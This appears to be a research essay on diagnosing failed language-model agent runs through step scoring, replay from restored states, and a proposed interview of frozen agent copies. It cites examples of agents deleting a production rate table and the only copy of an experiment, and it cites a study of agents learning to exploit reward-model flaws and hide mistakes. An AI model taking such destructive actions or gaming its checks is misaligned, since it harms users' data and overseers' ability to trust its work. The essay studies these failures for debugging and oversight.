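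To diagnose a failure, the method combines the scores of the word fragments in each step and selects the step with the lowest combined score. On the 184 runs of Who&When, it did better than scores based on the trained model's confidence alone. On the 58 long runs, it rivalled *AgenTracer* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model trained for this task on about 2,500 failures, which its developers labelled by replaying runs with changes and by planting errors. This is a good result for a method that needs no labels, but AgenTracer is an undemanding standard, since the paper describes the task as challenging even for that model.

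The test also departed from the theory because small open models such as Qwen3.5-9B scored runs that GPT-4o had produced. The scores therefore concern what a Qwen model should do in GPT-4o's place, not how GPT-4o would have continued. The software also cut off the beginning of any transcript longer than 16,384 tokens, so the method could not find a decisive error in the part that was removed.

There is better evidence that the score can compare whole runs. Using it to choose among eight attempts gave Qwen3.5-9B an average success rate of 62.1% across four benchmarks, compared with 54.7% for a random choice and 67.5% for a perfect one. The 62.1% is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best way of combining the scores for each benchmark and model.

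The result also depends on having the right earlier model. In an experiment with the puzzle game Sokoban, the researchers had trained the model themselves and knew exactly which version it started from. Using that version, selecting attempts by score gave a successful one for all 64 puzzles. With a related model as a substitute, selection was only 4.1 percentage points better than chance. Companies seldom release intermediate versions of their models, so outsiders usually have to use a substitute.

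### Can a training signal serve as a diagnosis?

The most serious problem with using step credit as a diagnosis is that it may be right only on average, which is enough for training but not for finding the error in one run.

The answer depends on the agent that continues the work. For an agent that took failing tests seriously, the reversed note would cause a much smaller drop, and the largest drop might be at another step. This dependence is useful to a developer who wants to repair one particular agent, but it is a problem if the score comes from a different model or if someone wants to know whether the step was wrong in itself.

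Credit based on the chance of success can also miss a bad action. If a backup of the old rate table happened to exist, deleting the table would not lower the billing agent's chance of success, but a developer would still want to stop the agent from deleting tables without checking. In the run where an agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space, the deletion probably raised the chance of a successful build, so the most harmful step of the run would have received positive credit. Human labellers can mark such an action as wrong, as long as they consider more than the task.

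A score also does not explain why a step went wrong. A drop of 0.31 at step 3 could mean that the agent misread the file, guessed the direction of the rates or copied them carelessly, and each of these needs a different fix. PRO-Step uses a process reward model that writes out its reasons before it judges a step, so a developer can check them. But those reasons are another model's interpretation of the transcript, and they can be wrong in the same ways.

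Step scores may become less reliable once developers train against them. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained with a process reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws, earning high scores without reasoning better. A developer who later used the same scorer to diagnose that agent's failures would tend to miss the mistakes the agent had learned to hide during training.

Supporters of credit assignment argue, with good reason, that a diagnosis is only a plausible explanation until someone measures the step's effect on success. In the billing run, the chance of success is 0.35 both before and after step 4, so writing the code at that step didn't hurt this agent's chances, even though the code converts money the wrong way and an expert could explain convincingly why it was a mistake. Nobody can see this by reading the transcript. The main exception to the argument is a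 habitual mistake, which hardly lowers the chance of success when it happens.

The reply is right about what a diagnosis has to show, but it does not justify most of the scores in use, which are estimated from other runs, other models or the final result rather than measured at the step in question. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, apply the stricter standard even in training. Because estimated step rewards are noisy, they train only on decision points where a different action demonstrably turned a failure into a success. To get the same kind of evidence about a failed run, an investigator has to go back to the suspected step and let the agent continue from there.

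## Does rerunning the agent from a chosen step settle the matter?

A replay produces the run that a diagnosis can otherwise only imagine. In the billing run, a test of the reversed exchange rates at step 3 would go like this:

1. Restore the files, the database and the tools to their condition just before step 3.
2. Give the agent the conversation up to that point, including the bug report and the one configuration file it opened.
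3. Replace the reversed note with a correct one.
4. Let the agent work until it submits, then run the usual tests.
5. Repeat this many times, and run the same number of replays with the original note left in place.

The agent has to make its own decisions after the change, because the test partly measures which later steps it takes. It may ignore the corrected note or catch an error it missed before. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), which studies agents that look up documents, points out that an edited transcript can't show whether an agent would pass a fault on or recover from it.

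### Why some replays must change nothing

Suppose an investigator suspects that the billing run went wrong at step 2. They restart the run just before that step, tell the agent to open both configuration files, and see it succeed in 15 of 20 replays. This is weak evidence against step 2, because the agent would succeed in about 14 of 20 replays even without the instruction. Restarting also gives it a fresh chance at every later step.

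A rerun with a corrected step can be compared with two uncorrected baselines. The agent can redo the step freely, or it can keep its original action and continue from there. With the earlier figures, correcting step 3 gives a success rate of 0.80, compared with 0.66 if the agent redoes the step unaided and 0.35 if it keeps the reversed note. The difference of 0.45 from keeping the note measures the harm the note did, while the difference of 0.14 from redoing the step measures how much the correction adds to simply trying again.

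Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built the second kind of control into a benchmark. They collected 62 failures by small models working in the simulated back office of an online shop, with an average of 66 steps each. A diagnosing model reads a failed run, names a step and proposes one replacement action. The benchmark then runs the agent five times from that step with the replacement and five times with the original action:

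score = (successes with the replacement − successes with the original action) / 5

Canale and Soulis chose failures from which the agent seldom recovered. When they replayed the agent's first irreversible action, the agent succeeded only 3.5% of the time. When they replayed the original action at randomly chosen steps, it succeeded 27.7% of the time, presumably because many of those steps came before the run had gone wrong. Without a control that replays the original action, someone who picked steps at random and changed nothing would seem to have repaired more than a quarter of the runs.

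### How many replays does a test need?

The number depends mainly on how large a difference the investigator hopes to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the comparison needs roughly this many replays:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In the billing run, the chance of success falls from 0.66 to 0.35 at step 3, a drop that takes about 40 replays per arm to detect. The smaller drop at step 2, from 0.70 to 0.66, takes about 2,100 per arm. A developer could reasonably run the first test but is unlikely to run an agent 4,200 times to learn whether opening one file did a little harm.

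Searching a whole run takes more replays than testing one suspected step. Forty replays from each of the twelve points in the billing run would come to 480. If no step mattered and the twelve tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. A transcript reader who narrows the search to two or three steps therefore saves a lot of work, even if the first guess is often wrong.

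Published studies use far fewer replays per failure. In one of Canale and Soulis's cases, the agent succeeded in three of five replays with a correction and in none of five without it. A gap that size would arise by chance about one time in six. Their averages over 62 failures are much more reliable than the verdict on any single failure. When they asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose all the failures a second time, its average score changed by 3.5 points, but its score on an individual failure changed by an average of 21 points.

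### What happened when researchers made the corrections

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested corrections on Magentic-One and on a team of agents that solves maths problems. Such teams often abandon one plan and try another, so DoVer splits a failed run wherever the agents made a new plan. For each part, a model picks a suspect step and rewrites the plan or an instruction at that point. DoVer then restores the saved state and reruns the team from there three times. The corrected runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on the harder web research tasks, 27.5% on the easier ones and 49.0% on the maths problems.

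Ma and colleagues count a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. By that rule, useless advice at step 2 of the billing run would pass 78% of the time. Their main results include no unchanged replays, so it is hard to tell how many of the rescues came from the corrections. The maths team had solved 91% of its problems at the first attempt, and some of its failures may have needed only another try. Ma and colleagues also tested two methods that criticise and revise the final answer, and neither rescued any of 26 failed web research tasks. But those methods start at the end of the run, so their failure does not show what an unchanged replay from the middle would have achieved.

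A failed correction can also be evidence against a diagnosis. In one run, a model thought that the browsing agent had been unable to find a data file, although the agent had already opened it. Telling the agent to open the file changed nothing. About 61% of the diagnoses on the harder tasks were inconclusive, however, often because the agents did not carry out the correction. One browsing agent was told to jump to the bottom of an article but could only scroll a page at a time. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three of these cases.

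*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tried three replacements for each step and held the step responsible if at least one turned the failure into a success. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). The rule makes it easy to blame a harmless step when an agent's results vary. At step 4 of the billing run, the chance of success is 0.35 both before and after the step. If the agent wrote equivalent code three times and continued from each version, at least one run would succeed 73% of the time, and the rule would then blame step 4.

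CausalFlow also didn't run many of its corrections. It ran the programs in its coding tasks, but for web questions and medical browsing it used a language model to predict how the corrected run would end. Bonagiri and colleagues checked samples of these repairs by hand and upheld 91% and 86% of them. The predictions may be accurate, but they are still judgements about runs that never took place.

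In *REFLECT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use replay to improve the diagnosis itself. Their method adds a message meant to repair the suspected error, reruns the agent, and uses the result to reconsider which step to blame. It located errors more accurately than other methods using the same model on all four benchmarks tested. They also tested a neutral message and a repair at the wrong step, which are the right controls. But according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the controls ran at a temperature of 0.2 and the repairs at 0, which weakens the comparison because the runs differed in randomness as well as in the message. Canale and Soulis do not count REFLECT among methods with a paired control.

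AgentDebug, another method, reruns the agent from the step it identifies as critical and gives the agent written feedback. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that its developers do not state how the rerun works. Good advice might also help an agent at any step, so a successful rerun shows that the advice was useful but doesn't show that AgentDebug chose the right step.

### Does it matter which step gets the correction?

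*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared suspected steps with others in 536 failed web tasks by three multi-agent systems. Its software replays the recorded model and tool replies up to a chosen point, then lets the agents continue live. At the suspected step, the agents also received an instruction based on what looked wrong.

| What the agents got | Failures rescued |
|---|---|
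| Instruction at the suspected step, one attempt | 20.15% |
| Replay from a random step, one attempt | 3.73% |
| Replay from the last step, one attempt | 1.31% |
| Complete rerun, up to three attempts | 6.90% |
| Complete rerun after reflecting on the failed answer, up to three attempts | 4.29% |

The instruction clearly helped more than a second chance alone. However, the replays from random and last steps included no diagnosis, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the chosen step from the effect of the advice, as Luan and colleagues acknowledge. A fuller test would also give the same advice at a wrong step and a neutral message at the suspected one.

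The low rate for random steps also differs greatly from the 27.7% in Canale and Soulis's simulated shop. The tasks, agents and replay methods were all different, so an investigator has to measure the rate for unchanged replays on the run in question rather than borrow it from another study.

Canale and Soulis offer better evidence about location, since every diagnosis in their benchmark includes a replacement action. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the agent's success rate by 45.2 points when it could choose any step, but by 28.1 when it had to correct the last one. Across all the models, corrections at the step that most other models had chosen raised the success rate by 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 at other steps. The second comparison may overstate the advantage of the popular steps, because models probably agree more on easy failures. Still, both results suggest that finding a good step helps,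 and that correcting a less suitable step can often work too.

The 13 models gained between 32.3 and 51.3 points, and no two differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the 62 failures persisted with every model. Some failures combine several independent mistakes, and one new action can't repair all of them. A failed correction is therefore weak evidence that the corrected step was harmless.

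In one of the shop runs, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five replays, compared with one of five with its original email. Two other models had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, which led to three successes, compared with none with the original step. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42. The agent then failed all five replays, though it had succeeded in three of five with the original refund.

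So a replay can find more than one step where a correction would save the run. Canale and Soulis accept this because their score rewards any correction that works, even if it isn't where the failure began. They describe an agent that skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Correcting either step would save the run, but a developer who wants to prevent the next failure would probably start with step 5.

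Choosing where to repair a finished run may also be different from choosing when to intervene in one still under way. Canale and Soulis had four of the models monitor the same failures as they unfolded and intervene once, before an irreversible action, without being shown how the run ended. GPT-6.1 Sol's gain fell from 45.2 to 30.6 points, apparently in part because it tended to intervene too early. The other three models did about as well as before.

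### Redoing a step without correcting it

To correct a step, somebody has to know what the agent should have done. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) avoids this by letting the same model take the step again and continue. If the outcome often changes, the run depended on something at or after that step.

The words "or after" can make an earlier step seem to matter more than the mistake. In the billing run, redoing step 1, where the agent only reads the bug report, leads to success 70% of the time. Redoing step 3, where it reverses the rates, does so 66% of the time. Step 1 seems to matter more simply because redoing it also gives the agent another chance at step 3. Shah therefore picks the latest step from which redoing the work still has a measurable effect. In the billing run this is step 9, the deletion, where 10% of fresh attempts would succeed. With only ten replays, though, there is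 a 35% chance that all of them would fail, and the method could miss step 9.

This rule agrees with the strong meaning of "unrecoverable". Comparing each step's success rate with the next step's would instead point to step 3, which has the largest drop.

Shah also has a way to divide the blame when two steps cause a failure only in combination. Suppose that a run fails only if both steps go wrong, and that each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent redoes it. The chance of failure is then:

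- 0.09 if the agent redoes both steps
- 0.30 if one mistake stays in place and the agent redoes the other step
- 1 if both mistakes stay in place

Adding the first mistake raises the chance of failure by 0.21 if the agent redoes the second step, and by 0.70 if the second mistake is already in place. The average, 0.455, is the first mistake's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member contributes to a joint result. The second mistake has the same value, so the two add up to the full rise of 0.91. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 in a test of this kind.

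That test and the paper's only other accuracy test both used a small artificial model with a known answer. These are sensible first checks, since a method that fails them can't be trusted on real runs. Passing them shows that the arithmetic works, but doesn't show that the method finds the cause of a real agent's failure.

### Is the restored run the same run?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should support the claim by running an intervention, in which the agent continues from the same restored state with only that part of its history changed. They add that researchers should measure how faithfully they restored the state. They found several methods that run interventions, including DoVer, REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay, but no reported measurement of this kind for any of them.

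Their own experiment shows how restoring a saved state can go wrong unnoticed. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. A computer draws its random numbers from a fixed sequence determined by a starting value, the seed. Each tool call in this environment used the next number, but the saved states did not include the run's position in the sequence.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored five copies of each state, all with the same seed. The copies' contents had matching digital fingerprints, and the copies behaved identically in all 24 cases. But they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. When the researchers also restored the position in the random sequence, every difference disappeared. Comparing the copies with one another would not have exposed the problem, because they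 all shared it.

The final grades were the same in every case because a fixed script, rather than a language model, chose the actions and retried failed calls. The experiment therefore shows that a common check can miss a faulty restoration, but not that such faults change the conclusions of agent studies. A model might respond to an extra tool failure by changing its whole plan, or it might just try again.

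If both arms of a comparison start from the same restored copy, the difference between them is valid for that copy, but it may not explain the original run, especially if the copy lacks a file or login that the agent had used. In a second environment, AppWorld, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that copying back the saved database files had no effect until they also cleared the versions held in memory. The software gave no error message, so an investigator could have missed the problem and tested the wrong state in both arms.

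It may be impossible to reproduce the model's replies exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model run by an outside company, and the replies differed in all four comparisons. Investigators who use such models have to compare success rates over many replays. The random draws in those replays need not match the original ones, but the restored situation still has to be equivalent to the original.

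The result of a rerun also depends on whether the investigator changes only the agent's history or its environment too. If someone edits the billing agent's history so that it never deleted the rate table, but leaves the table missing, the agent faces a situation that could not have arisen. To test the effect of the deletion, the investigator must also restore the table.

### Where replay reaches its limits

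Testing the deletion would be easy but would require a copy of the database from before step 9. Some actions can't be reversed by restoring a copy, such as a payment to a stranger or an email that a customer has already read. Shah excludes real tools with side effects and uses simulated ones. That is safer, but the result then depends on how well the simulation matches the real service.

Websites change between the run and the replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia answered the original agent's request but refused the replayed agent's because it had sent too many requests. Recorded pages solve this only up to the changed step, because the corrected agent may then ask for a page that nobody saved. People cause the same problem. A colleague who answered the agent's question last week can't answer it again without remembering the first time, and a recorded answer doesn't help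 if the agent now asks a different question.

A correction can also give away the answer. If an investigator tells the billing agent which way round the rates are and what the invoice total should be, the agent may succeed from almost any step before the deletion. Bonagiri and colleagues showed their repairing model the correct answer and told it not to use the answer directly. On a set of difficult web questions, this full method repaired only 21.9% of failures, and withholding the answer lowered that by 21 percentage points. On programming tasks, withholding it did no harm, probably because the tests already showed whether a repair worked.

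Canale and Soulis limit this by allowing only one action and removing or shortening any free text in it. Corrections that made the agent read something it had skipped gained 41.1 points, nearly as much as the 46.5 gained by those that redid the faulty operation. The two kinds applied to different failures, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a correction can work well without doing the agent's job.

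Finally, a sound decision can fail by chance. *MAGMA-GEN* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that may choose the right object and then drop it. To create training examples, a model suggests a correction, and a simulator tests it from the same state with the same disturbances, such as an unstable grip or an object the camera misses. Only actions that lead to success are kept. Robots trained on this data recovered from 26.25% of errors that the researchers introduced, compared with 16.66% for the best alternative. The alternatives also differed in how they collected their data, so the gain can't be credited to the replay test alone.

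Keeping the disturbances the same makes a comparison fair, but it shows only which action was better under those disturbances. Judging whether the original decision was sound takes replays with fresh disturbances. Agents that work with software need the same test. When Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 repeats failed. A rerun can also succeed by luck. In one complete rerun, the agents gave the accepted answer to a question about snow in Chicago, but they still lacked the weather records and had relied on general patterns. If an agent usually succeeds when it repeats its original action, the recorded failure may have been due to bad luck rather than a mistaken decision at that step.

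## What would a critical decision interview for an agent failure look like?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used the critical decision method to investigate a failed run by a language-model agent. Researchers have interviewed language models for purposes other than investigating a particular failed run. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) describes interviews in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ranked the attributes of immigration applicants and explained their rankings. *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models* describes interviews with ChatGPT and human experts to collect knowledge about a subject.

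Developers also question agents informally. HOAi's *just ask the model why* describes a voice agent that hung up on callers. The agent would look up a caller's address and ask what it could help with, then say goodbye and end the call if the caller said "Thank you". HOAi recommends finding the turn where the agent went wrong and asking the model for its reason, because it "usually knows". This is one company's experience, not a controlled comparison.

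The interview described below is therefore a proposal. The closest procedure researchers have tested is one for reviewing an AI system that plays a computer game.

### After-Action Review for AI

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to discuss training exercises. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted it for people who know a field well but have no training in AI. A facilitator takes one such person, the assessor, through seven steps:

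1. The facilitator explains the situation and how the review will work.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. The assessor predicts what should happen next.
4. The assessor watches the agent act and describes what happened.
5. The assessor suggests why it happened, and then sees an explanation generated from the agent's own calculations.
6. The assessor proposes changes and considers whether to trust the agent with such decisions.
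7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for several decisions, the assessor sums up what went well and badly.

The agent never answers a question in this procedure, so a test of the procedure shows whether structured questions help the person doing the diagnosis, but not whether an agent's answers would be useful.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, ran such a test with 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken a class in AI. A coin flip assigned 33 of them to the procedure and 32 to a control group. Both groups watched an agent play a version of StarCraft II in which two sides send troops at each other along two lanes. The replay paused at two decisions, and everyone predicted the agent's next move. They then saw part of the agent's search tree, which shows the actions it considered and the positions it predicted would follow.

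The tree contained ten faults, which the researchers took from the agent's real behaviour, exaggerating those that were too subtle to notice. In one fault, the agent expected its opponent to have two troops of a certain type in the next round, although the opponent's only building for that type could produce just one. Both groups marked whatever looked wrong. The AAR/AI group also wrote why they thought the agent had acted as it did and what they would change, and had to finish one row of the tree before starting another.

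| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that identified a fault | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were statistically significant, the last one narrowly (p = 0.046). AAR/AI users found about three times as large a share of the faults as participants without it. Khanna and colleagues also write that AAR/AI users were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio.

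More than half of the gain could have come from reporting more problems. If the control group had made 13.2 reports each at their usual accuracy, they would have found about 17% of the faults. The AAR/AI group also spent longer on the task. But people who report twice as many problems would normally be less accurate, and this group was more accurate, so the questions probably did more than make them thorough.

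The results may not carry over to language-model agents. The faults were false predictions in a readable search tree, which a language model does not have, and nobody had to work out which decision lost the game. The researchers also told everyone in advance that the agent would lose, so the study did not test whether hiding the outcome helps.

### Building the timeline and finding the decisions

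Unlike a fire commander's interview, which starts from memory, an agent's interview can start from the log. For every step, the investigator lists what the agent had read by then, what it wrote, what it did and what changed in its files. The investigator also sets aside runs that ended because of a fault in the harness at this stage, since questioning the agent about them is pointless.

Reading a long log is hard even for people who work with agents every day. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers whose agents' runs lasted from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had set an experiment's sample size to 20 instead of 2,000.

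Suh and colleagues built a workspace that displays a run as a tree, showing which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and why. In a test with 14 researchers, participants reported understanding the agent's decisions better and finding the work less demanding than with an ordinary chat workspace. These self-reports don't measure how many errors participants found, but a tree like this would be a good first draft of the timeline.

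An agent may not write down the alternatives it passed over, so the investigator also needs another way to find decision points. One is to restore the agent's exact context before each step and ask 20 copies for their next action, without letting them continue. With the frequencies from the earlier examples, the billing agent's copies would typically do the following:

- Before step 2, about 9 of 20 open both configuration files, where the original opened one.
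- Before step 3, about 14 note the exchange rates the right way round.
- At step 5, once the test has failed, about 8 take it seriously.
- Before step 9, about 13 leave the old rate table alone.

At step 1, all 20 copies would read the bug report, so nothing suggests a decision there. The investigator has to group the copies' actions by effect, because two differently worded commands may do the same thing.

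Sampling can miss habits. If the agent dismissed failing tests 98% of the time, there would be about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that all 20 copies did so, and step 5 would then look like no decision at all. Such moments still count as decision points under Klein and MacGregor's definition. The investigator should also ask a stronger agent or a human expert where they would have acted differently, and should include every irreversible action. In the simulated shop that Canale and Soulis used, runs averaged 17 such actions, including the agent's final declaration that it had finished.

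All this requires a saved copy of the agent's situation. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) recommends saving an agent's state before each decision point, but warns that doing this in live systems costs money and slows them down.

### Who should answer each question?

An interviewer studying a fire commander's decision can question only the commander. Someone investigating an agent's decision can look for the answer to a similar question in the transcript, put the question to copies of the agent as it was at that moment, and ask someone more capable.

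| Probe | Look for in the transcript | Ask the frozen copies | Ask a stronger agent or an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues | What evidence had reached the agent? | Which of these results matters most now? | What stands out to you? |
| Goals | What did the user request? | What should this step achieve? | Is that the right aim here? |
| Expectations | Did the agent predict a result? | What do you expect to see next? | What would you see if the plan were wrong? |
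| Missing information | Which relevant sources had it not opened? | What are you unsure about? | What would you check before continuing? |

Comparing the columns is more informative than reading any single answer. If an expert immediately points to a line that none of the copies mention, the agent probably missed a cue. If the expert misses that line too, the tool's output may be unclear, and the developer should improve the tool. When the copies' answers and actions all fit one reading of the situation, the investigator can record that reading without claiming the agent has beliefs like a person's. Ezell and colleagues take the same approach to what they call cognitive errors.

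In 32 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record already contained evidence against the error when the agent made it. Asking about cues at that step could reveal that evidence. In another 36 runs, the evidence appeared after the error but before the failure, so the investigator should also ask about cues at later steps.

The interviewer should put each question to several fresh copies of the agent. *Lyfe Agents* (2023), a simulation of characters in a virtual world, asked each character the same question three times and treated consistent answers as firmer beliefs. Consistency helps gauge how firm a belief is, but copies of one model can all be wrong in the same way.

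### Keeping the outcome back

In automated reviews, the reviewer usually knows the outcome from the start. A prompt in *MemComposer* (2026) for reviewing failed customer-service runs includes the company's policy, the reference solution and the checks that the run failed, with instructions to find the first turn where the agent's own output was wrong. This is a sensible way to look for a mistake, but a reviewer who has the solution will find it hard to judge how the situation looked to an agent without it.

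In the proposed interview, the interviewer, a person or a model, first sees the task's requirements and the run only up to the step in question. The investigator also includes some successful runs so that the interview itself doesn't reveal that a run failed. The interviewer lists the decision points and records the answers, then learns the outcome and goes through the run again to make a second list. The investigator keeps both lists and looks more closely at any decision that appears only on the second, since it may seem important only in hindsight.

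The first pass will miss a lot. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening parts of coding runs, without seeing the outcomes, and judge whether the runs were already past recovery. It identified 18.2% of the lost runs when it knew only the task's name, and 28.8% when it also knew the requirements. The first pass can also raise false alarms. Canale and Soulis's five supervising models, which did not know how a run would end, each intervened in 1 to 8 of the 25 runs that were going to succeed.

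So the first pass reconstructs the agent's situation, and the diagnosis has to wait until the second pass, when the outcome can serve as evidence.

### Interviewing the billing agent

Suppose the configuration file lists a rate of 1.08, meaning dollars per euro. The failing test converts €100 and expects $108.00, but the agent's code returns $92.59. The investigator has marked steps 2, 3, 5 and 9 as decision points and questions 20 new copies of the agent at each one. The answers below are invented, but they match the agent's behaviour in the earlier examples.

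| When | Question | Plausible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 3 | Which way round are the rates, and how do you know? | 14 copies choose dollars per euro and 6 choose euros per dollar. None can cite a file. |
| Before step 3 | What would settle it? | 17 suggest the documentation or another configuration file. |
| Step 5, after the test fails | What could explain this result? | 12 blame an unreliable test. 8 suspect the conversion. |
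| Before step 9 | What should the deletion achieve? | 18 want to remove a table that the new code does not use. |
| Before step 9 | What if something else still needs the table? | 15 assume that someone has a backup. |

The answers about step 3 show that the agent was guessing. The transcript confirms that it had not opened the second file and that it recorded the direction of the rates as a fact in its note. Asking what would settle the matter may have prompted the idea of checking, so those answers do not show that the original agent thought of it. They do suggest a repair, since the agent apparently knows where to look once reminded.

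At step 5, the investigator shows the test result to a stronger agent, which notices that 92.59 is 100 divided by 1.08. The code was dividing where it should have multiplied, so the number that the original agent dismissed as unreliable was direct evidence that the note was reversed. Step 5 was therefore a missed cue as well as a poor decision.

At step 9, the transcript contains no search for other code that uses the table and no backup command. A human expert would probably ask why the agent was allowed to delete production data at all. The interview has now moved from a decision to a missing safeguard, which is a flaw in the system rather than in any step.

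The investigator asks the hypothetical questions last and answers them by rerunning the agent. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes software that compares what an agent did with anything else it could have done, for agents whose choices and surroundings have been formally modeled. No such model exists for the billing agent, so the investigator has to restore each step and run the agent with and without the hypothetical change.

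| Change | Success with the original action | Success with the change | Replays needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the note at step 3 | 0.35 | 0.80 | About 15 |
| Take the test seriously at step 5 | 0.12 | 0.70 | About 8 |
| Keep the table at step 9 | 0 | 0.15 | About 45 |

The last column uses the same formula as before, which is only approximate for samples this small. The three tests take about 136 replays in total, compared with 480 for searching the whole run.

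The developer gets three findings instead of one decisive step. The agent should check units before relying on them, and it should compare a failing test with its own assumptions. It should also be unable to delete a table that has no backup.

### How the interview compares with other methods

| | Interview (proposed) | Transcript auditing | Step scoring | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How did the situation look to the agent, and where could it have acted otherwise? | Which step looks wrong, and why? | How much did each step help or harm? | Does changing this step change the result? |
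| Evidence used | The log, frozen copies, and a stronger agent or expert | The transcript, sometimes with the right answer | Labels or results from many runs | New runs from a restored state |
| Output | Several decisions, missed cues and hypotheses | Usually one step and an explanation | A number for every step | A difference in success rates |
| Cost | Hundreds of short model calls and some expert time per run | One or a few model calls per run | High for training, low for each run afterwards | Dozens of partial runs per suspected step |
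| Characteristic mistake | Believing a plausible story | Choosing a conspicuous later error | Blaming a sound step for how the run ended | Crediting a change for a lucky rerun |

The interview would be most useful when an agent acts sensibly on a wrong view of its situation. Zhao and colleagues found that in 57.9% of their failed coding runs, the decisive error came from ignoring, forgetting or misinterpreting available information. The largest group, 30.7% of all the runs, acted on an unverified assumption. One agent tried to create a directory with `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got a message that `sudo` was not found. It concluded that it lacked permission and eventually created the directory somewhere else. An auditor could spot this mistake too, but an investigator who questioned copies of the agent could also learn whether it usually reads the message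 that way and which wording would prevent the misreading.

The interview could also help with failures that the transcript does not explain. *SearchAuditor*'s benchmark includes only failures for which annotators could justify the critical error from the transcript, and only runs by models that reveal their reasoning. We can learn little from its results about an agent whose log contains actions but no reasoning. Frozen copies of such an agent can still show what it tends to do and how it interprets a tool's output.

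A list of several decisions often describes a failure more accurately than a single step does. In some of Wang and colleagues' runs, two independent faults led to the failure. A method that must name one step leaves out one of these faults, so the developer may fix the other and see the agent fail again.

The agent's copies are less helpful when the agent lacked the necessary knowledge, because they lack it too. This was the case in 24.0% of the failures Zhao and colleagues studied. The interview also cannot prove what caused a failure, because proving that requires reruns.

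The interview is also impractical for large numbers of runs. Sampling all twelve steps of the billing run and asking four questions at each of four decision points, with 20 copies each time, takes 560 model calls. A thousand such failures would take 560,000 calls, not counting expert fees or agent reruns. A developer with that many failures should have a model audit the transcripts, group similar cases and interview the agent about a few of them. A single incident may justify an interview if it harmed someone.

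### Would the answers just be good stories?

A sceptic would say that language models can produce a fluent reason for almost any action, and that asking for more detail only produces more of them. If HOAi's voice agent explains that it took "Thank you" for the end of the call, it may be making the same guess anyone would make from the transcript. Asking 20 copies of the agent doesn't help, because they share the same training and may all invent the same story. A structured interview might even make matters worse, because an investigator with a neat table of answers could feel too confident to run a proper test.

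I think much of this is right about questions that ask for reasons, but most of the proposed interview does not depend on those questions. When 6 of 20 copies reverse the exchange rates, the investigator has observed what the agent does. The investigator can also check the record to see whether the agent opened the second file. The remaining answers are used only to suggest reruns, and even a false explanation can suggest a useful rerun. With the voice agent, a developer could have the caller say "Thank you, I have a question" and count how often the agent still hangs up. If an answer suggests nothing that can be checked, the investigator should leave it out of the diagnosis.

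This defence may weaken the case for questioning the original agent, because if answers matter only for the tests they suggest, another model's suggestions may be just as good. The defence also fails when nobody can rerun the agent, for example because the developer has withdrawn the model. The investigator then has at most the copies' accounts, and should present them as guesses.

### An experiment that would test it

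The basic test is to have people or models diagnose the same failed runs with and without the interview. It would need three groups:

- One group reads the log and the outcome in the ordinary way.
- Another follows the interview and questions copies of the agent that failed.
- A third follows the interview but puts the same questions to a different model of similar ability.

All three groups should get the same amount of time and computation, because the AAR/AI group's extra time makes that study hard to interpret. No investigator should see the same run twice. Each investigator would name up to three steps, propose one replacement action for each, and submit these answers before anyone reran the agent. Otherwise the interview groups could use the reruns to find the answers they will be scored against.

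Half the runs could contain planted errors, so that the experimenters know which step went wrong. To plant an error, they should take a successful run, sample the agent's own alternatives at one step, and choose a mistake that it makes in perhaps one run in five. They would then insert the mistake, let the agent continue, and use replays to confirm that it sharply lowers the success rate. The usual method, which is to add an instruction that causes the error, would give the interview an unfair advantage. If the instruction made the agent do something it would never normally do, all 20 copies would act differently at that step, and sampling would expose the error at once.

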